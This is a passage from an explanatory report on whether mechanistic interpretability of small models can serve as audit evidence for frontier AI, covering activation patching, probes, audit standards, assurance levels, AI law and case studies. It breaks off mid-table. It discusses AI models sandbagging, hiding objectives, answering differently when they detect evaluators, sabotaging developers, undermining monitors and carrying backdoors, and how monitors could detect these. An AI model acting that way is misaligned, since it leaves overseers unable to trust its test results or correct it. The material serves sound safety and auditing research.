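# Can explanations of parts of small AI models serve as evidence in audits of frontier systems?

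## Explaining model components and auditing AI systems

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, and in almost all cases nobody knows what algorithm those parameters implement. Researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps decomposition, description and validation. By its standard, understanding a network's mechanisms should let someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal.

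In an AI audit, an outside party examines a developer and its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Under its proposal, auditors would have secure access to non-public information, including the insides of models.

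That access matters because two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently. One may use a sound method and the other a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that output tests cannot distinguish the two until the shortcut fails. A mechanistic explanation might distinguish them. Such an explanation describes how components compute a behaviour, and researchers can test it by intervening on the network. But the most detailed explanations cover small models, usually one behaviour at a time. It is far from obvious that explanations of such small parts can support an audit's conclusions about a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable models of its time together with the software and safeguards around it.

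### Inside a transformer

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, it has a simple form:

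vector after layer L = input vector + all attention outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each term contributed, which makes transformers unusually easy to take apart.

A layer's attention output comes from several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between token positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and writes the result to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back into the residual stream. MLP layers often transform information or supply stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called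 a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study separately, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in the space of vectors. Its activation is the value it takes on a particular input. The weights are the numbers set in training, and they stay the same for every input.

### Why neurons rarely match concepts

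Labeling neurons one by one mostly fails, because many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection. Sharkey and colleagues make the broader point that networks do not naturally divide into the components of their architecture.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features in directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every feature affects the first neuron, and a reading of −0.5 on that neuron alone could come from either the second or the third. If only one feature is active at a time, the two neurons' readings together identify it. A space with thousands of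 dimensions has room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the interference between features can be small.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small artificial networks. The paper expresses fair confidence that superposition also occurs in real models, but much less confidence that the particular geometry found in the small networks does. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

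To look for feature directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They have used SAEs to extract millions of features from large models, many of them easier to label than neurons. But the sums of features only approximate the original activations, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features may play no causal role.

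### One activation patching run

A circuit is a set of components and connections claimed to carry out one behaviour. The standard way to test such a claim is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input and measures how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, explains patching with two prompts and three runs of the model.

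1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model outputs "Paris". Save the activations.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in". The model outputs "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information is probably elsewhere, and the researcher tries another layer or position.

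A common measure of the shift's size is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is +4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and +2 in the patched run. The patch has then covered 6 of the 8 points between the Colosseum and Eiffel Tower runs, or 75%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives, but warn that it also rises when a patch merely lowers the logit of the wrong answer. In models of up to 6 billion parameters, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations.

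The prompts also limit what the test can detect. Both sentences above are English prompts for a landmark's location, so a component that encodes only that the answer is a city has much the same activation in each, and patching it has no visible effect. A patching result is evidence only about behaviour within the range of prompts that produced it.

The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. A necessity test can make an important component look minor. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disrupting one changes nothing, so testing heads one at a time misses both. Researchers have found backup heads in real models that become active when another head stops working. In one study that Heimersheim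 and Nanda cite, this compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

To score a whole circuit, researchers keep it intact and ablate everything else. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use this formula:

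faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full-model score − ablated score)

The ablated score is the model's score when every component is ablated. Suppose the full model reaches a logit difference of 5, the fully ablated model 1, and the circuit alone 4.2. Faithfulness is then (4.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the task, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

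It is easy to read too much into this number. It can exceed 1, because some components make the right answer less likely and a circuit that omits them can outscore the model. For the same reason, a circuit with only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may score near 1, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem. Mueller and colleagues respond with two measures. One rewards components that help performance, and the other penalises any departure from the full model's performance, in either direction. An auditor would usually care more about the second, since the behaviour under investigation may be unwanted.

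Faithfulness also differs from completeness, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines as whether the circuit includes all the important paths that affect the output. If two heads are interchangeable, a circuit that includes only one of them can be perfectly faithful and still omit a working route to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it describes. The rest may be harmless noise or the cases an auditor is looking for, and the auditor can't tell which from the score.

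### What a probe shows

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher collects activations from honest and dishonest answers, labels them, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the property.

A probe that predicts a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses that information. Later layers may not use it, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. To test for use, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour changes, the information probably mattered, though imperfect deletion can damage other things as well. The model may also use the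 information without any change appearing, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Probes can still be useful in an audit, because a warning system only needs the information to be present. A probe that doesn't fire is harder to interpret. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a probe for "cat" trained on limited contexts, which could miss cats in metaphors if the model represents those along another direction.

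### From research finding to audit conclusion

Researchers might find that, on a certain set of prompts, three attention heads in a certain model carry the name of a city. They chose the model, the prompts and the behaviour, and a partial result is respectable as long as they describe it as partial. Auditors answer a question that someone else has set about a named system, and a customer, insurer or regulator may act on their conclusion. They can express more or less confidence, for which Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels, but they cannot replace the question with an easier one.

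Brundage and colleagues describe two problems that apply directly to explanations of components. The first, which they call an abstraction error, is evaluating a component in isolation and treating the result as sufficient to judge the overall system. The second is that systems change. Developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users behave differently, so a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached can mislead within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

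An explanation must therefore meet four conditions before it can support an audit conclusion. It must be true of the part studied (correctness), account for enough of the model (coverage), hold for the audited system in use (transfer), and bear on the claim the audit makes (relevance).

An explanation can be correct and still fall far short of what an audit needs, as a hypothetical case shows. Researchers study a small model on prompts such as "The maximum dose is 40 mg. Give the patient", and find one attention head that copies the number into the answer. When they patch in the head's activation from a prompt that says 60 mg, the model outputs 60. This works on 980 of 1,000 prompts, further tests give consistent results, and the explanation is correct. A company then cites the explanation as evidence that its frontier medical assistant never recommends an overdose.

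Coverage fails because the explanation of the head covers only prompts that state the limit, and nobody has studied how the model produces a dose when the prompt gives none. Transfer fails because the assistant runs on a much larger model with a search tool, and nobody has checked whether it has such a head or needs one. Relevance fails because the assistant could copy "40 mg" correctly and still advise taking it every hour. Repeating the study on the deployed assistant would fix transfer but not coverage or relevance.

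### Presence and absence

How much of a model investigators need to understand depends on what the audit claims. Suppose they find a circuit in the audited model that makes it write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and they can switch the behaviour on and off. This establishes that the model has a fault, even if they understand nothing else about it.

A claim that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, covers the whole model and every input it might receive, so any unexplained part could contain the fault. Behavioural tests also leave gaps, which is why Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that need mechanistic methods. Their survey also describes mechanistic explanations as often incomplete. Auditors therefore need interpretability most for the claims that require the most complete explanations.

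Auditors can settle for less than proof, but then they need to know the detection rate: the probability r that the audit finds a fault that is present. If the probability of a fault was p beforehand, and the method never raises false alarms, then after an audit that finds nothing it is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If p is 10% and the audit finds nothing, a detection rate r of 95% lowers the probability of a fault to about 0.6%. A rate of 50% lowers it to about 5%, and a rate of zero leaves it at 10%. Auditors cannot measure r on the audited model, because they don't know which faults it has. They have to measure it on other models with known faults, and then argue that the same rate applies to the audited model.

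## What auditors, laws and safety cases require of evidence

Financial auditors, like AI auditors, have to reach conclusions about something they can examine only in part. They follow written rules on what counts as evidence and how much of it a conclusion needs. AI auditors have no settled equivalent, so the financial rules are a useful starting point, even though a model is very unlike a set of accounts.

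### Evidence in a financial audit

The central rule on audit evidence is International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national bodies adopt with local changes. One current version is *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB). It requires auditors to obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim under test and its reliability. Auditors need more evidence where they judge the risk of error to be higher, and less where the evidence is better. But more evidence may not make up for poor quality, so even a large number of well-tested circuits would not help much if they came from the wrong model.

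The relevance of evidence depends on what kind of error the auditor is looking for. Checking the bills in a company's books is a relevant test of whether it has overstated what it owes its suppliers. The same test is useless for finding understated debts, because the missing bills were never entered. To find those, the auditor has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and the suppliers' own statements.

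Interpretability researchers mostly find a circuit or feature and then test whether their description of it is right. This is like checking the bills already recorded in a company's books. To support a claim that something is absent from a model, they need a search that could find components missing from their list.

Under the standard, evidence is usually more reliable when it comes from an independent source and when auditors obtain it directly. If the company relied on its own specialist, such as an actuary, auditors must evaluate that person's competence and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it supports the claim in question. Auditors would have to make the same checks before using findings from a developer's in-house interpretability team.

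The standard also warns that asking people questions ordinarily isn't enough to show that there is no material misstatement, and that people may carry out a procedure differently while an auditor watches. Language models can also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the identity of the supposed user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so auditors who read only the text have lost that clue.

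Financial auditors do sometimes claim that something does not exist. To check that a company has no secret side agreement with a customer, they can ask the customer, but no third party can confirm that a model has no hidden objective.

Under ISA 500, consistent evidence of different kinds ordinarily gives more assurance than each item alone. An explanation of a few components might therefore strengthen a behavioural test, though it could never replace one. How much it adds depends on whether the two methods miss the same faults. If each detects half of all faults, together they detect 75% when their misses are independent, but only 50% when they miss the same faults.

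The IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500 in August, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027. The board has chosen general principles over rules for particular technologies, so it probably won't settle how to treat evidence from inside a neural network.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial practice also has two levels of confidence. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), a staff guide to the board's standard for sustainability reports, describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and limited assurance as substantially lower but still meaningful to the people who rely on it. A financial audit gives reasonable assurance, and a lighter review gives limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, practitioners state an opinion that the information meets the criteria in all material respects, while for limited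 assurance they state whether anything they saw during their procedures led them to believe that it doesn't.

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* applies both levels of assurance to subjects other than past financial results, which makes it a closer fit for claims about AI models. It defines the levels by engagement risk, the risk that practitioners reach an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, but sets no percentage for an acceptable risk.

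If p is the prior probability of a fault and r is the detection rate, this risk is roughly p(1 − r), the chance that a fault is present and the audit misses it. To keep it at 1%, auditors need a detection rate of 90% when p is 10%, but only 50% when p is 2%. Financial auditors can estimate p from long experience with similar companies. Auditors looking for hidden objectives in a new kind of model have no comparable experience, so they must rely much more on the detection rate.

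Practitioners may accept an engagement under ISAE 3000 only if they expect to be able to obtain the evidence they need. So if a developer asks for reasonable assurance that its model has no hidden objective, and the auditor has no method with a known detection rate, the auditor should decline or agree on a narrower claim.

### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues adapt this practice into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their methods include red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Each level includes the access provided by the levels below it.

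| Level and duration | Access to models | Examples of methods | What auditors can still miss | Readiness (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions; logits and written reasoning | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming | Capabilities that need sophisticated prompting or training to appear; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
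| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Partial access to internals; ability to remove all safeguards | Repeat a sample of the company's tests; use internals to investigate sandbagging | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Weights and activations of all models; training data | Comprehensive interpretability research; automated monitoring for changes | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
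| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure | Hardware verification; unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways of evading checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In their sample conclusion for AAL-1, which reads like limited assurance, the auditors report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

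Auditors at AAL-2 use model internals narrowly, to look for signs of sandbagging and other behaviour that could distort test results. A signal that often accompanies sandbagging would be enough for this, even without a full account of the model, if auditors knew how often it appears when a model sandbags and how often it raises a false alarm.

"Comprehensive interpretability research" appears only at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible. They don't specify how much of a model the research would have to explain. They accept that unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques may remain even at this level. The additional methods at AAL-4 mainly guard against deception by the company. Those methods can't establish whether a model has a hidden objective, because even an honest developer may not know.

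At AAL-2, auditors also confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, which addresses one part of the transfer problem. A correct finding can still mislead, because a developer may run internal models with broader permissions than its public product, and the audit may not cover them. A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm once surrounding software lets it chain many tool calls over a long task.

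The date for AAL-2 depended on investment in standard methods and protecting company secrets. In September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit.

### The case for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access to its weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input or weights), auditors can search systematically for inputs that cause harmful outputs, fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal computations. The paper also argues for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help auditors examine how the model was developed and target their tests better.

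Interpretability is only one of those uses of white-box access. Auditors can run gradient-based attacks or fine-tune a model without knowing what any component does. The case for access is therefore stronger than the case for mechanistic explanations as evidence, and a regulator could accept the case for access without accepting such explanations.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for internal evidence. They say behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or set bounds on its bias, but cannot show that it is free of deception or hidden objectives. A model that hides a property throughout the evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

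That argument holds for perfect concealment, where a behavioural test has a detection rate of zero. If concealment sometimes fails, a clean result is some evidence, though weak. The weakness of behavioural tests also doesn't show that interpretability does better. Seth and Sankarapu call interpretability necessary but not yet sufficient. They favour a pilot using probes, activation patching and comparisons before and after training, rather than a near-term legal mandate.

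### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rules. Article 55, in force since August 2, 2025, covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable models. Providers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The article doesn't require evidence from a model's internals, but it could come to do so without an amendment if interpretability became a standard part of evaluation, because the protocols and tools must reflect the state of the art.

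The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to comply. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code as also requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the developer can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Developers must give participating evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, logits and written reasoning. Another of the institute's summaries, *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists a further duty to minimise underperformance and deception by the model during tests.

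The Code comes close to requiring interpretability evidence. Its signatories have to give outside evaluators access to their models and take seriously the possibility that test results are deceptive. But access to activations only allows evaluators to gather evidence. They might use it to run a probe or mount a stronger attack, or they might not use it at all.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu note that it sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be. Under a permissive reading, a heat map of the words that supposedly influenced an answer might be enough, even though it would reveal very little about how the model computed the answer.

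SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required a third party to make a safety determination, according to Seth and Sankarapu. SB 53, which the state enacted later, relies on disclosure and incident reports instead. In their analysis, the evidence it accepts consists of behavioural tests and documentation. Brundage and colleagues find that the EU Code fully covers the risk from unintended system behaviour, the category in which they place misalignment, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, cover only part of it.

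A developer can therefore comply with a law even when nobody outside the company can check the underlying claim. Seth and Sankarapu judge that verifying the claims under SB 53 would require access that independent verifiers don't currently have at scale, and that structured access could partly close the gap for Article 55. They base these judgments on the voluntary access that evaluators commonly had in 2024 and 2025.

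### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Voluntary access may go further than the law requires. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

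Under ISA 500, direct access would make the evidence more reliable, but lost independence would make it less reliable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to the redaction rights and argued that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every development role. If he is right, a team without interpretability researchers could not assess the developer's interpretability work, however much access it had.

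The redaction rule could matter especially for mechanistic evidence, because details of a model's internals may well count as proprietary. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't judge whether the explanation behind it was correct or how much of the model it covered.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The developer usually writes it, and auditors can then check it claim by claim. This structure makes it easier to see which claim an interpretability result is meant to support. An explanation of one component might establish one premise of the argument.

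The most detailed attempt to build such a case on interpretability is hypothetical. Roger Grosse published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2024. He presented it as a way to get feedback, not as company policy. ASL-4 was to be a future level in Anthropic's safety policy, for models that might be able to contribute to a catastrophe. In the post's scenario, developers also can't rule out that their model could sabotage their work, behave well only during tests, or undermine the systems that monitor it.

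The interpretability sketch rests on the claims that the model can't sabotage its developers or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor on its internal features, and that it can't behave differently in testing and deployment without getting caught.

1. **Find the features.** They train an SAE or a similar tool on every layer, list concepts related to sabotage, and search for features that match. A weaker model, one too limited to pose a sabotage risk itself, labels the features. The developers also instruct or push the model to misbehave and record which features activate.
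2. **Sort them by hand.** Deception might be a feature of moderate concern, since it can appear in harmless text. An intention to carry out a harmful plan would be of high concern.
3. **Monitor the model in use.** If a high-concern feature activates, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.
4. **Test for sandbagging.** The developers give the model a statement that it is under test, or that it is in unmonitored use, and adjust features related to truth so that it treats the statement as true. Its capabilities should not be significantly higher in the supposed unmonitored setting, and it should never take an opportunity to misbehave there.
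5. **Keep the features out of training.** If training penalised these features, the model might learn to misbehave without activating them.
6. **Validate on known faults.** The developers run the monitor on three model organisms, which are models that someone has deliberately trained to have a fault. High-concern features must activate every time one misbehaves and stay inactive in benign situations. Switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour, which shows that they help cause it.
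7. **Estimate what the SAE could have missed.** The developers measure how few training examples can plant a backdoor, meaning a fault that appears only in a specific context. They also measure how many examples the SAE needs to learn a feature, and then train it on enough data to learn the features of any such backdoor.
8. **Try to defeat the whole procedure.** One team builds models with hidden faults, and another tries to catch them, as in the auditing games that other researchers have run.

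For the seventh step, suppose 200 examples can plant a backdoor and the SAE needs 50 of them to learn the corresponding feature. The SAE must then be trained on at least a quarter of the model's training data. If it needs 500, even the whole training set contains too few.

Grosse thought missing features "seems hard to deal with" as a problem, and warned that the experiment might need an unreasonable number of samples or features. He also doubted that a clean set of high-concern features exists. A feature for harmful plans may well activate when the model writes about a fictional villain. The harm may sometimes lie in how features combine in a circuit, so that no single feature would reveal it. Features may also change meaning over a long conversation. Adjusting the truth features might produce activations so unusual that the model behaves oddly, which would spoil the sandbagging test. Labelling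 the subtlest features could require a model powerful enough to be a sabotage risk itself.

The sketch requires developers to show only that some SAE features activate whenever the model misbehaves, not that the features accurately describe the model's computation. A claim about detection is much easier to test than one about mechanisms. But the case then depends heavily on whether detection transfers from the model organisms to real misalignment, which Grosse acknowledged might arise through different mechanisms.

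Three model organisms would also be a small sample. A monitor that detected only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To exclude a detection rate below 95% with the same confidence, developers would need to catch 59 out of 59. Even that calculation assumes the test models are a random sample of the faults that might occur, which they wouldn't be. The final contest between teams adds evidence, but Grosse had no clear rule for when the defenders have won. If the defenders lose a round, improve the procedure and win the rest, they may just have fitted it to the available model organisms.

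Of the other two sketches, one relied on containing a possibly hostile model and the other on analysing the incentives that training creates. Grosse judged that none of the three fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and he expected a real safety case to combine several approaches.

Anthropic tried to assess its deployed models a year later. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reviewed the report. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and traced nine routes to catastrophic harm. He found that real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

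## Case studies of small models explained in detail

Grosse's interpretability sketch would require developers to recognise harmful computation inside a very large model, but researchers have come closest to fully explaining a computation in much smaller models. Two studies from 2022 and 2023, one of arithmetic and one of a simple language task, supplied much of the method. Later researchers have extended and complicated their findings and used the studies as test beds. In November 2025 OpenAI tried a different approach, training models to be easier to explain.

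### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and each input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check every one. They used 30% of them for training.

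At first the network memorised the training examples and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

The network had learned trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with every possible answer. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers using the identity

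cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. For c = 17, the angle is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1 and the total is 5. (This counts the frequencies equally, though their weights in the trained network differ somewhat.) The wrong answer 25 scores almost as high at k = 14, where its cosine is 0.998. At the other four frequencies its cosines are −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, so its total is only about 1.4. With only one frequency, many wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one.

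A sum of these cosine waves explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in one frequency. The interventions are more convincing than these fits. When the researchers replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the network's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The output weights use the neurons' activations along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Blocking those directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.7 expected from random guessing.

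The 70% improvement also shows that the explanation describes a slightly cleaner algorithm than the one the network runs. This difference hardly matters here because the original loss was already tiny.

This explanation passes demanding tests of correctness and covers most of the network on every possible input. Nobody could check every possible input to a language model. Even for this small model, the tests don't prove that the explanation is correct, though other researchers have since written proofs about small transformers. The result isn't directly relevant to any claim an auditor would make about a frontier system.

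The training history is more suggestive. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's loss on unseen pairs stayed flat, while its loss using only the five key frequencies was already falling. Someone testing outputs would have seen no progress while the mechanism was forming. But Nanda and colleagues could calculate the second loss only because they had already found the frequencies in the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when performance on unseen pairs would jump.

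### The Clock and the Pizza

Even a small change to the network can make the explanation wrong. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza*, their paper, calls the algorithm above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the line identifies the sum. A network can find the line using absolute values, which its neurons compute easily. The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, which a transformer can do with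 attention.

The Pizza has a weak spot. Numbers opposite each other, such as 5 and 11, have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross. Its scores shrink as the two numbers get further apart:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The networks compensate by using several circles, each of which places different pairs opposite each other. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy, three circles gave 91.4%, and the full network gave 100%.

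When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of that network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%, which is within the range that Barez and colleagues give for a typical circuit. Their range doesn't measure quite the same thing, but an explanation can score this high and still describe the wrong algorithm.

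Which algorithm a network used depended on its architecture. An ordinary network used the Clock, while one whose attention the researchers had fixed at a constant used the Pizza. As they gradually turned attention on, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Both kinds gave perfect answers, so testing accuracy on every possible input could not have distinguished them.

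Many networks used neither algorithm. Both algorithms require the numbers to lie on circles, and only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged them that way. The figures for two, three and four layers were about 10%, 12% and 6%. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other solutions unexplained. They deliberately varied the strength of attention, so these rates don't describe ordinary transformers, but they are a rare count of how often a known explanation could apply.

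Other researchers looked for what the solutions have in common. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the trigonometric account to study how networks learn other mathematical operations, such as combining permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different solutions share a single algorithm when described more abstractly. A more abstract description would apply to more networks, but an auditor relying on it could miss faults specific to one solution, such as the Pizza algorithm's weakness on opposite numbers.

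Multiplication modulo 113 had looked much harder to explain than addition, because the analysis that revealed a few frequencies for addition found a dense mixture of them for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using the wrong mathematical transform. With a transform suited to multiplication, the pattern is sparse again, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. An analyst who finds no simple mechanism may have used the wrong tool, which makes it harder to show that a mechanism is absent.

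### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a real language model, GPT-2 small, rather than networks that only did arithmetic. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80%, probably because it requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other possible token.

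An easy way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that roughly carry out these steps.

| Class | Heads | Function in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and record its position |
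| Induction | 4 | Do much the same, using the records of the previous token heads |
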